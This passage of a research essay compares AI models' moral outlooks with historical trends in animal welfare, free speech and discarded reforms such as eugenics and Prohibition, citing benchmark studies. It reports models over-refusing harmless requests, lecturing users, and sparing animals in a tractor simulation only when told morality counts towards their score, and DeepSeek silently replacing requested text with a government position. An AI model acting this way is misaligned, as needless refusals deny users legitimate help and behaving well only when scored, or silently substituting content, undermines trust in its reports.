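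The second test gave the opposite result. In it, two boats are sinking, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs, and the respondent can save only one boat. The models nearly always chose to save a single human, even over 100 animals. A score of 15 means always choosing the humans, and 0 means treating one human and one animal alike.

| | Humans against dogs | Humans against pigs |
|---|---|---|
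| Seven models | 13.4 to 15.0 | 14.3 to 15.0 |
| American adults | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| American children aged 5 to 9 | 0.2 | 4.6 |

In the third test, a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same disease and there was only enough medicine for one. When the two had equal mental abilities, people still favoured the human, but every model was indifferent. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five of the seven models favoured it.

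Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models base their answers on mental ability rather than species. This would explain the answers about the boats if the models rated humans far above dogs in mental ability. But the chimpanzee questions mentioned mental ability explicitly, which may have led the models to treat it as the deciding factor. Models may also have been trained on these published questionnaires and learned which answers look enlightened.

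These models show more concern for animals than Americans do on the scale, but less in the boat scenarios. To match the direction of moral progress, they would have to stay on the same side of public opinion when the question changes.

### Reasoning and pressure

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes ANIMA, a test of how models reason about animals. Another model grades the answers to 26 questions on up to 13 criteria, such as whether an answer considers the animals' interests and admits uncertainty about which animals can feel. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, which uses the test's earlier name, gives scores of 0.72 for GPT-4.1, 0.70 for Grok 4 Fast and 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5, out of a maximum of 1.

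These scores partly measure agreement with the people who wrote the criteria. Haiku lost a mark for choosing to save a wild boar over a farmed pig on the grounds that the boar mattered more to its ecosystem. The grader called this prejudice, though many conservationists would find it sensible. Nobody has published human scores, so ANIMA can't show whether models are ahead of or behind the public.

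*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep to a position once they have taken it. Its benchmark, MANTA, has 1,088 five-turn conversations. The user first asks an ordinary question in which an animal's welfare is at stake, such as which citrus-spraying bark collar to buy. The user then raises welfare directly and spends the last three turns arguing against the model's answer, for example by saying that most people don't agonise over this, that higher standards would ruin farmers, or that one decision makes no difference among billions of animals.

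A grading model scored how well each position held up, from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.66, while the other five averaged between 0.31 and 0.51. The average across all seven was highest for companion animals (0.60), followed by wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40). Westerners' concern for these animals follows roughly the same order. When asked about sardines, the models almost never mentioned welfare until the user did.

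The scores are rough. The grader gave considerably higher scores than the three human experts, who hardly agreed with one another. Claude also had an advantage in the first turn because an earlier Claude model wrote the scenarios. And a model that concedes a point isn't always failing, since it's reasonable to become less confident about shrimp after hearing that scientists disagree about whether they feel pain.

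### Booking a bullfight

Models' statements about animals poorly predict what they do when nobody mentions animals. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools to search for and buy tickets. In one of the 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Two of the seven options exploit animals (a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls), and the others include a flamenco show. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options and ran each version three times, which gave 156 results per model.

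A model choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time, and none of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, most of the others between 21% and 40%, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 only 19%.

The harmful option was always the closest match to the user's request, so random choice is the wrong standard for judging the models. A human travel agent might well book the bullfight too, but the test included no human agents for comparison. The results show that models usually prioritize the user's request, but they don't show that models care less about animals than people do.

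When the system prompt described a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, the models avoided harmful options more often. The increase ranged from 17 to 77 percentage points across models, and Opus reached 94% avoidance. The models could evidently tell which options were harmful, but most acted on this knowledge only after the company had expressed concern.

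Models also avoided some activities far more than others. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. Brazilek and colleagues used web searches, news articles and Wikipedia to measure what share of the public discussion of each activity concerned animal welfare. Models tended to avoid an activity more often when that share was larger (a rank correlation of 0.58). With only 13 scenarios, this is suggestive at best, but it is what we would expect if models repeat existing criticism instead of extending a principle to new cases.

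### Driving over pigs

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would use fuel to spare animals while driving tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 of about 200 units of fuel. All nine models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls.

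Whether the models drove over animals depended mostly on whether the instructions included a line counting the drivers' morality towards their score. With the line, five of the six models that reasoned before answering drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met, while all six drove over at least 84% without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature when it had the line, but called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when it did not.

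People playing a video game might drive over the pig too, although the instructions told the models to treat the shift as real. But the size of the change is hard to reconcile with a settled concern for animals. Even with the line about morality included, adding four bullet points about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals that Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over from about 4% to 39%.

Every model killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. In MANTA, by contrast, models had defended wild animals more firmly than farmed ones. The models may have spared farmed animals more often partly out of respect for their owners' property.

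### Developers and training

Developers have published little about how their models should treat animals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among many things to weigh, without specifying how much weight they should get. A 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, included an example about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The preferred answer left the decision to the user, and the answer to avoid recommended adoption. A model that follows this guidance will often do what the user asked. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk but requires no particular test for it.

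Training can easily change how a model reasons about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 invented documents that presented concern for animals as normal for competent institutions and AI assistants. The model scored 77% on ANIMA, while a copy trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%. After 5,000 examples of ordinary training unrelated to animals, both scored about 52%. These changes seem to reflect the most recent training data rather than a discovery about the moral importance of animals.

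### Ahead of the trend or level with custom

Models are ahead of the American public on general statements about animals, which matches the direction of the decline in support for animal testing. On particular uses of animals, they are close to present custom. They treat dogs differently from pigs and fur differently from meat, much as Westerners do. When they act for a user, they seldom protect an animal unless someone has brought up ethics. There are no human results for those tasks, so we cannot conclude that models are behind the public.

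The Swiss referenda give similar evidence. Barmettler's 48 proposals included a ban on animal experiments and an end to factory farming, both of which voters rejected. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on all but one of the 48, so it must have rejected at least one of these two, though it may have been repeating a result from its training data.

It is less clear whether models resemble educated people in particular. None of these studies compares models with graduates or reports how models answer Gallup's question about medical testing on animals. Graduates tend to call this testing acceptable, although the trend is towards calling it wrong. Researchers could ask current models the question in a few minutes. A model that usually called the testing acceptable would resemble Americans with postgraduate degrees, and one that usually called it wrong would be further along the trend than the people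 who probably wrote much of its training text.

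## Free speech and paternalistic refusals

Liberals have argued for centuries that people should be free to say unpopular things and to take their own risks. A chatbot's refusal to write an offensive joke or explain a dangerous hobby seems to conflict with both ideas, so its values could go against the liberal trend here even if they follow it on divorce or the treatment of animals.

### From Milton to Mill

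In *Areopagitica* (1644), the poet John Milton attacked an English law that required a licence for every printed book. He thought truth would win an open contest with falsehood, though he didn't extend this freedom to Catholics. Locke's main argument for religious toleration was that force can make people attend a church but can't make them believe its doctrines. He excluded atheists and churches whose members owed obedience to a foreign ruler. He also wrote that the law protects a man's goods and health from other people, not from his own carelessness.

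That last remark is an objection to paternalism, which means restricting people for their own good. John Stuart Mill turned this objection into a general rule in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own physical or moral good is not a sufficient reason. Others may still argue with him, plead with him or warn him.

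Mill gave opinions especially strong protection, because anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they cannot be wrong about it. He drew the limit at incitement, so a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Causing offence is not enough to justify punishment, since almost any opinion that someone would want to suppress offends somebody.

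The law has moved toward Mill's position on some subjects and away from it on others. England stopped licensing books in 1695 and decriminalised suicide in 1961, and most Western countries have repealed their laws against contraception and gay sex. But governments have also made seat belts compulsory and banned drugs that Victorians could buy from a chemist, and many European countries have outlawed hate speech since the Second World War. Paternalism about morals has declined while paternalism about safety has grown, so a model that refused to write a love scene would go against the historical trend, but one that refused to discuss drug doses would be in line with it.

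### American tolerance since the 1970s

The General Social Survey asks whether a person with controversial views should be allowed to give a speech in the respondent's community, teach in a college, or have a book in the public library. The examples include a communist, an opponent of all religion, a homosexual, someone who wants the military to run the country, and someone who believes that black people are genetically inferior.

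In *On the Seemingly Relentless Progress in Americans' Support for Free Expression 1972-2006*, Davis found that tolerance of all five groups had risen. In *Trends in Public Attitudes about Civil Liberties, 1972-2014*, Smith, Son and Schapiro (2015) used eight more years of data and identified racists as an exception. Between the first survey and 2014, average support across the three questions rose by 32 points for homosexuals and 21 points for communists, but by only 2.5 points for racists.

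Tolerance of the racist speaker has since fallen. The unweighted counts in the General Social Survey's *spkrac* and *spkcom*, the codebook pages for the two speech questions, give these shares of people who answered yes or no:

| Year | Would let a communist speak | Would let a racist speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 56% | 62% |
| 1990 | 66% | 64% |
| 2018 | 70% | 58% |
| 2024 | 66% | 49% |

The survey's move from interviews to the web probably doesn't explain the recent fall. Between 2018 and 2021, when the method changed, tolerance of the racist fell by 9 points but tolerance of the communist rose by 3. Peter Levine, who studies civic life, found in the 2021 and 2022 data that the drop in tolerance of racist speakers came entirely from people on the left. He also found a smaller decline in tolerance of anti-religious speakers, which seemed to come from the right.

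### The changed role of education

For decades, political scientists found that graduates, liberals and the young were the most tolerant of every kind of unpopular speaker. *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* (Chong, Citrin and Levy, 2022) showed that this no longer holds for racist speech. The paper combined the three questions into a scale from 0 (no tolerance) to 1 (full tolerance). Among Americans born before the baby boom, graduates scored about 0.20 higher than non-graduates on tolerance of racists. Among millennials and younger people, the gap has disappeared. Graduates of all ages remain more tolerant of communists, atheists and supporters of military rule.

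Chong and colleagues attribute the change to arguments, common in universities since about 1990, that demeaning speech harms the equality of the people it targets. Support for racial equality was associated with more tolerance of racist speakers in older generations, but with less in younger ones. The American Civil Liberties Union changed too. In 1978 it successfully defended the right of neo-Nazis to march through Skokie, Illinois, home to many Holocaust survivors. After it defended a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville that turned deadly, a leaked memo proposed that, when choosing cases, the organization also consider how the speech would affect marginalized communities.

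The restrictions people favour go well beyond racial slurs. Chong and colleagues asked California voters whether a public university should withdraw its invitation to a controversial speaker. Some of the invented speakers held fairly ordinary views, such as opposing affirmative action in admissions, but support for letting them speak never exceeded 61%. Liberals were less tolerant than conservatives of nearly all the speakers, including some who insulted white people or the Catholic Church.

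Mutz (2024), in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, doubts that the General Social Survey measures tolerance well. Tolerating a view requires disliking it first, and few Americans still feel threatened by atheists or communists. Part of the long rise in tolerance may therefore be a decline in fear. Mutz asked people to choose the group they liked least from nine on the left and nine on the right, then asked about that group's rights. In October 2022, half of them chose a racist group. Graduates tolerated their chosen group more than non-graduates did, even when it was racist. Democrats were less tolerant than Republicans, and not only of racist groups.

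The newer norm of restricting offensive speech is more characteristic of liberals and the young than of the university-educated, so it is too simple to call it a class-specific value. Education still increases tolerance on Mutz's measure. On the older measure, it no longer increases tolerance of racists, but it doesn't reduce it either.

Whether the norm goes with or against the trend depends on the starting date. In 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer found that only 27% of Americans would let a communist give a speech, so tolerance has grown a lot since then, even if some of the growth reflects declining fear. A model that would ban a racist speaker goes against that growth but fits the shift in American opinion on racist speakers since 1990, although about half of Americans would still let one speak. The recent fall may not be only American. Techdirt reports that, in a comparison of 33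 countries, support for free speech fell further in Japan and Israel than in the United States.

### What models refuse to write

Early chatbots could be too cautious. In 2023 some users found that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 2, released the same year, could refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, refused many harmless requests that contained alarming words.

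Outright refusals of ordinary material later became rare. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to copy out 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and its successor, GPT-5, 1.2%. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

GPT-4.1 objected to the subjects less often than even the 3.9% suggests, because about 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the model gave this reason for refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs and copied out more than 380 longer pages. GPT-5 also improved somewhat less than the figures suggest. It often offered a neutral summary or a redacted version instead, and Dai and colleagues did not count a response as a refusal if it failed to do what the user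 had asked without saying so.

Their data show little sign of one-sided political refusal. Among American politicians, GPT-4.1 refused pages related to Biden most often, followed by Trump and Kamala Harris. In September 2025 it began refusing several pages on abortion. When the researchers repeated the requests 100 times each, it openly refused the general page on abortion 88 times and the page on anti-abortion movements 75 times. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion also rose from 0% to 20%, but only two pages accounted for the increase, and the model cited medical details in them. Texas was passing a law against abortion pills by mail that week, but Dai and colleagues rightly say they can only speculate about a connection.

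Omissions are harder to measure than refusals. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models, most of them from 2024, about 2,371 political figures in six languages. They counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and the Russian YandexGPT omitted the most, but they also gave shorter answers, and Noels and colleagues call the results not clear cut. Refusals showed a clearer pattern. Two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and two Chinese models when asked about people born in China. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

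This kind of caution is not a political lean. Gemini also refused to vote on nearly all the short summaries of Swiss referenda, and most current models decline to say whether abortion should be legal. But unlike a model that refuses to discuss abortion, a model that only withholds its opinion can still explain both sides.

### How models refuse

The newest study, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), sent 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, 200 requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. The models refused 77% of the time. They refused 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialized advice, which covers medical, legal and financial questions. Because the study used only requests labelled unsafe, it doesn't show how often models refuse harmless ones.

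The tone of refusals has changed. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason (92% for Claude Opus 4.6), while only 6% cited the developer's rules. Models also condemned the request in about 40% of their refusals on suicide and self-harm, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental response. Mill would have let a friend scold someone for a bad plan, but scolding a person in distress may not do them the good it is meant to do.

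Li and colleagues also cite research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. In 1851, a chatbot with this habit would have refused to help hide an escaped slave, even if it said slavery was wrong, because the Fugitive Slave Act made hiding one a crime.

### The developers' rules

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is close to Mill's view on personal risk. It lists autonomy and access to information among the values Claude should weigh. Under the constitution, when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. It also lists needless warnings and unrequested moral lectures as faults. On contested political questions, Claude is supposed to give balanced information and, by default, withhold personal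 opinions.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat a user's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values. OpenAI still sets firm limits on what users can ask for. Care could justify protecting a user in a way that respect for agency would forbid, and the list alone doesn't resolve that conflict.

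### A week without food

Suppose a 40-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she plans to consume only water for a week. She asks what the fast will do to her body, which symptoms mean she should stop, and how to start eating again. Fasting is legal, but a long fast can disturb the heart's rhythm, and eating too much afterwards can cause a dangerous change in the body's salts.

The model could refuse and tell her to see a doctor. The harm principle doesn't support a rule that keeps this information from her, because she puts only herself at risk. Refusing may not protect her either, since she might fast anyway without knowing that the first large meal afterward can be dangerous.

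Mill distinguished warning people from stopping them. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and let him decide whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill accepted warning labels on poisons for the same reason. The model may therefore tell her that fasting is much more dangerous for people with diabetes or a history of eating disorders. However, if it gives only the warning and doesn't answer her three questions, it has still refused to help her.

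A full answer would cover all three questions and include the warning, since she also asked about the dangers. Such an answer fits Mill's principle best, and it is probably also the safest for someone who has already made up her mind.

Mill's principle is hard to apply here because the message doesn't reveal the sender's age or state of mind. Mill excluded children, and he allowed people to restrain someone who was delirious or too agitated to think. Some senders will be fifteen, and some will have anorexia. A developer has to choose a response for everyone who might send the same message. To take invented numbers, if 1,000 people sent it and 30 of them had an eating disorder, a refusal would withhold the information from 970 people to protect 30, who could find fasting advice elsewhere in a minute. A higher share of vulnerable people would make caution more reasonable. So would a clue in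 the conversation, such as a mention of homework or a very low body weight, because it would be evidence that one of Mill's exceptions applied.

### Whether a refusal restricts anyone

A company can reply that Mill's principle doesn't apply to it. The principle limits the use of power against a person's will, and a company that declines to write about fasting doesn't stop anyone from fasting or from reading about it. Newspapers also turn down articles. Forcing a company to write something would itself restrict freedom of expression. On this view, refusals are compatible with Huemer's broad liberalism because they involve no coercion.

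But Mill worried about social pressure as well as laws, and thought public opinion could be more oppressive than a government. Only a few companies make the leading chatbots, and each company's rules apply to all its users, so a chatbot's refusal matters more than a refusal by one of many newspapers. Dai and colleagues compare chatbots with search engines, which also decide what people see. A search engine returns a list of sources, while a chatbot usually gives one answer, often without a source. People who rely on one assistant, or whose school or employer provides only one, may not look further.

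The company has a partial defence. The models that Dai and colleagues tested had little overlap in the subjects they refused most, so someone turned away by one could often get an answer from another. Noels and colleagues recommend a diverse market over strict regulation. But switching models works as a remedy only if users notice that something is missing. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek sometimes replaced it with the Chinese government's position. An open refusal threatens free inquiry much less than such a substitution, because the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

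The reply about private companies also fails when a government is behind the refusal, because Milton attacked that kind of state control over printing. DeepSeek refused 31% of the pages on topics that China censors, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Chinese law requires AI companies to produce content that reflects "core socialist values", so the company may have little choice.

### Trend, recent norm or commercial caution

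Commercial caution best explains most of the Western models' refusals. GPT-5 declined to copy Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect" on the legal ground that the allegations in it might be defamatory. Refusals also changed from month to month and differed between two models from the same company. A moral outlook absorbed from the training text would probably have produced more consistent refusals.

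Refusals of demeaning language look more like the recent norm against offensive speech. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page on ethnic stereotypes because it contained derogatory claims about protected groups, even though the page described the stereotypes without endorsing them. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff has said that alignment training plays down free speech. But declining to write something doesn't imply that others should be forbidden to say it. All eight models in PoliticsBench supported letting a speaker with extreme views give a talk, so their stated opinions may be more tolerant than their refusals suggest.

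None of these studies asked models the General Social Survey's questions. A researcher could ask models whether a racist and a communist should each be allowed to speak, and compare the answers with those of the public, 49% of whom would allow the racist and 66% the communist. Allowing both would fit the older liberal tradition, while allowing only the communist would fit the norm that has spread since 1990.

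Developers' written rules have moved closer to Mill's position on personal risk, and models refuse ordinary material outright less often. This matches the long decline of moral paternalism, but it may have a different cause. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI announced its emphasis on "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after a change of president. In July the new administration said the federal government would buy only "ideologically neutral" models. Users also dislike being refused. A company that loosened its rules to win customers and contracts could tighten them again if a lawsuit or another change of government made caution more profitable.

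## Reforms that educated progressives backed and later abandoned

In the 1920s, many educated Americans thought that the state should sterilise people with supposedly bad heredity and ban the sale of alcohol. They regarded both policies as progress, but hardly anyone does now. Because we know how these cases ended, we can use them to test any current argument that educated opinion is ahead of the public, for example by checking whether the same argument would have supported sterilisation in 1927.

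### The eugenics movement

Eugenics was a movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. Its founder, the English statistician Francis Galton, wanted to lower the birth rate of the "unfit" and raise that of the "fit". *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era* (Leonard, 2005) describes American eugenics as popular "to the point of faddishness". In 1928, colleges offered 376 courses on it. One eugenics manual sold a million copies in two years, and the American Eugenics Society held "fitter family" competitions at state fairs.

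Supporters of eugenics had little else in common. Galton was a social conservative, while Karl Pearson, another founder of modern statistics, was a socialist. John Maynard Keynes, H. G. Wells and the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger were all eugenicists, and Teaching American History also lists Theodore Roosevelt and the black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois. Hansen (2018), reviewing Leonard's later book *Illiberal Reformers*, agrees that eugenics was accepted science, not a marginal pseudo-science. According to research that Leonard cites, only one geneticist, Thomas Hunt Morgan, publicly rejected the eugenic account of bad heredity before the 1930s.

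Reformers often combined eugenics with policies that still look progressive. Many economists who favoured a minimum wage expected it to destroy jobs, and some counted this as a benefit because it would expose the "unemployable", whom the state could then segregate or sterilise. The textbook *Applied Eugenics* (1918), by Paul Popenoe and Roswell Johnson, supported a ban on child labour partly because poor parents would have fewer children if they couldn't send them to work. It opposed free school lunches because they made children cheaper to raise.

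Historians disagree about how closely eugenics was tied to progressivism. Law & Liberty's *Eugenics, American Progressivism, and the 'German Idea of the State'* quotes the historian Rudolph Vecoli, who called Wisconsin's sterilisation law "a Progressive measure" because Progressives campaigned for it and passed it. Critics have accused Leonard of cherry-picking quotations, and Magness defends him in *The Progressive Legacy Rolls On*. The critics are right that many of the progressives' opponents held the same views about race and heredity. But educated reformers commonly supported eugenics, which is all the comparison with language models requires.

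### Carrie Buck's case

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Virginia's 1924 law let the heads of certain state institutions order the sterilisation of inmates they judged to have hereditary insanity or "imbecility". The state tested the law on Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster parents had her committed to a state institution after their nephew raped her and she became pregnant. Her mother was already an inmate there.

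The Supreme Court approved the operation by eight votes to one. Writing for the majority, Justice Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*, argued as follows:

1. The state can ask its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare.
2. It can therefore ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State".
3. Preventing "degenerate" people from being born is better than executing them for crimes or letting them starve.
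4. The principle behind compulsory vaccination also covers "cutting the Fallopian tubes".

Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Buck's side had also objected that the law applied only to people in institutions, and he replied that the state could start with them and reach others as its means allowed.

Holmes's comparison of forced sterilization with vaccination is poor. In the case he cited, Massachusetts had fined a man five dollars for refusing a vaccine that his whole town had to take, whereas Virginia selected particular people and sterilized them. Holmes was probably also wrong that three generations of Buck's family were "imbeciles", since her daughter made her school's honour roll before dying at eight.

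According to Cohen's *Imbeciles*, 28 of the 48 states had sterilisation laws by 1931. Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell* puts the eventual number of states at 31 and the number of people sterilised at almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. Sweden, whose population was about a twentieth of America's, sterilised more than 60,000 people between 1941 and 1975, over 90% of them women. Nazi Germany sterilised roughly 400,000.

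### Opposition and decline

In Cohen's account, the Catholic Church was the main obstacle to the American laws. VoegelinView's *the origins and development of catholic opposition to eugenics* describes political and scientific objections as well as objections based on natural law. One Catholic argument could sound like a liberal defence of bodily autonomy, although Patheos notes that Catholics sometimes said it did not protect convicted criminals. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent in Buck's case, was a devout Catholic, but he wrote no opinion. In 1930 Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation and contraception in the same letter. Someone who followed the Church would therefore have agreed with later liberal opinion on sterilisation but not on contraception.

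Some of the opposition to eugenics was secular. In Britain, the Liberal politician Josiah Wedgwood fought a 1913 law that allowed the confinement of the "mentally deficient" because he saw it as an attack on individual liberty. Eugenics began in Britain, but in 1931 the House of Commons voted down even a bill for voluntary sterilisation.

American eugenics declined from the 1930s, partly because its association with the Nazis discredited it and partly because geneticists lost confidence in its methods. Eugenicists had relied on family trees, which show that a trait runs in a family but not that it is inherited. Charles Davenport, who ran the movement's main research office, claimed to have found a genetic basis for love of the sea. Harvard withdrew its job offer to the geneticist Raymond Pearl after he attacked eugenics in 1927.

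The other causes Leonard gives for the decline of eugenics had little to do with anyone recognising a moral mistake. The immigration quotas of the 1920s, which eugenicists had supported, cut arrivals from southern and eastern Europe from about 730,000 a year before the First World War to about 20,000. Birth rates then fell during the Depression, and a shrinking population began to look like a bigger threat than births among people eugenicists considered unfit.

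Better science did not always end support for sterilisation. In a discussion of biological errors about race, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal wrote in 1944 that Western culture must still contain "countless errors of the same sort that no living man can yet detect". He and his wife Alva rejected racism but promoted an expansion of Sweden's sterilisation laws.

### What an observer in 1927 could have known

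In 1927 compulsory sterilisation looked like progress. It was spreading from state to state with the support of scientists, and the Supreme Court had just approved it. Eugenic ideas were influential in nearly all the non-Catholic countries of the West, as well as in Japan, China and Latin America. By 1933 Popenoe could boast that sterilisation laws covered 150 million people. The million copies of that manual suggest that the movement also reached beyond professors. Its main weakness as evidence of a long trend was that it was recent, since Indiana had passed the first of these laws only in 1907.

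An observer could also have checked the eugenicists' arithmetic. Many of them believed that "feeble-mindedness" came from a single recessive gene, so that only people with two copies were affected. If a share *q* of all the copies of the gene in a population are the harmful version, then about *q*² of the people are affected. If none of those people have children, the share after *n* generations is

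*qₙ = q₀ ÷ (1 + n × q₀)*

Suppose that 1 person in 100 is affected, so the gene's starting frequency, *q₀*, is 0.1. Sterilising everyone affected would cut their number by 17% in the first generation, but cutting it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. The decline is slow because healthy people carry most copies of the gene. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917. The result was embarrassing for anyone who promised to eliminate the condition, but a determined eugenicist could still have thought a 17% reduction worthwhile.

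The policy's content was a better warning. Compulsory sterilisation fails all three of Huemer's conditions for broad liberalism on its face. It ranks people by supposed biological worth, treats some of them as a drain on the state, and forces surgery on them. Supporters could have replied that the coercion wasn't gratuitous. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Eugenical Sterilization* (1929), a defence of the policy, cites benefits to the patient and reductions in crime and poverty. That reply addresses the coercion, but the policy still ranks people by supposed biological worth.

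This test is easy to apply now that few people think a low score on an intelligence test reduces anyone's moral standing. Many educated people did think so in 1927, but some people were already making the liberal argument. Wedgwood had objected in the name of liberty, and even according to the 1929 defence, the early laws were generally unpopular.

Knowing who supported sterilisation would have been much less useful. Popenoe and Johnson wanted both to end child labour and to control "unfit" families, so an observer could not have used the approval of educated reformers to predict which policy would last. Religious approval was no more reliable, since some Protestant pastors campaigned for eugenic marriage laws.

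### Alcohol prohibition

Maine banned the sale of alcohol in 1851, and about a dozen states copied it within a few years, though most soon abandoned their bans. The campaign revived after the Civil War. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, argued that drunken husbands beat their wives and spent the family's wages, and also campaigned for women's right to vote. The Anti-Saloon League later organised Protestant churches into a powerful lobby. In January 1919 the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment. From the following year, it banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them.

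Prohibition had broader support than eugenics. Its supporters included the social reformer Jane Addams and the Yale economist Irving Fisher, a co-founder of the American Eugenics Society, but also Henry Ford and millions of rural Baptists and Methodists. Most Catholic and German immigrants opposed it, and the war with Germany made it harder for German-American brewers to defend themselves.

An observer in 1919 had good reason to think Prohibition would last. All but two of the 48 states eventually ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, and no amendment had been repealed before. Finland, Iceland, Norway and Russia also banned some or all alcoholic drinks in this period. But none of the large Catholic countries did, which could have been a warning that the ban might not last.

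Americans drank less at first, perhaps a third as much as before, but by the end of the 1920s consumption had risen much of the way back. Smuggling made gangsters rich, and the Depression made the lost jobs and taxes harder to justify. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed the ban in December 1933. Finland had ended its own ban the year before.

Huemer's conditions are less decisive for Prohibition. It applied to rich and poor alike, at least on paper, and its supporters wanted to protect women and children who had few legal ways to protect themselves. But it also stopped millions of moderate drinkers from buying something that harmed nobody else. Mill made this objection in 1859 when he attacked the Maine law in *On Liberty*. He would have let the state punish a man for getting drunk if he had been violent when drunk before, but not stop other people from buying wine. A liberal observer in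 1919 could have seen that the ban was hard to justify, but the case against it was much weaker than the case against sterilisation.

### A model with the educated opinions of 1920

A language model trained on what educated American reformers wrote up to 1920 would probably have reflected the following views, among many others.

| View in 1920 | What happened later | Huemer's conditions |
|---|---|---|
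| Women should have the vote | Became nearly universal | Meets them |
| The law should limit child labour | Lasting federal limits from 1938 | Meets them |
| The state should sterilise the "unfit" | Abandoned | Fails them |
| Immigration law should favour certain races | The United States ended its national quotas in 1965 | Fails them |
| The law should set a minimum wage | Lasted, but without the eugenic argument | Unclear |
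| The country should ban alcohol | Repealed in 1933 | Unclear |

The model's support for women's suffrage and limits on child labour would have followed the long-term trend. Its support for sterilisation and racial selection would have gone against it, and its support for prohibition eventually would have too. A model can also support a policy that lasts, such as the minimum wage, for reasons that later generations find repellent.

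Comparing the model with recent history would not have exposed its mistakes. On a direction score based on changes in the law between 1900 and 1920, the model would have gained points for supporting sterilisation and prohibition, because the law was moving towards both. Applying Huemer's conditions would have classified four of the six views correctly and left the other two undecided.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the table includes only views whose outcome we already know. Listing only abandoned reforms makes the educated reformers of 1920 look foolish, just as listing only women's suffrage, limits on child labour and factory safety would make them look far-sighted. To estimate their reliability fairly, we would need a list of everything they campaigned for, regardless of what happened next.

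### Models trained on old books

Researchers have begun to build something like this imaginary model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete twelve sentences on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. They sampled each sentence 25 times and usually treated the side a model took most often as its answer.

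The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. Talkie answered that the death penalty for murder is "justifiable" and that marriages between people of different races are "unsuccessful" because racial differences prevent harmony. We would expect this if models largely repeat the moral opinions in their training text.

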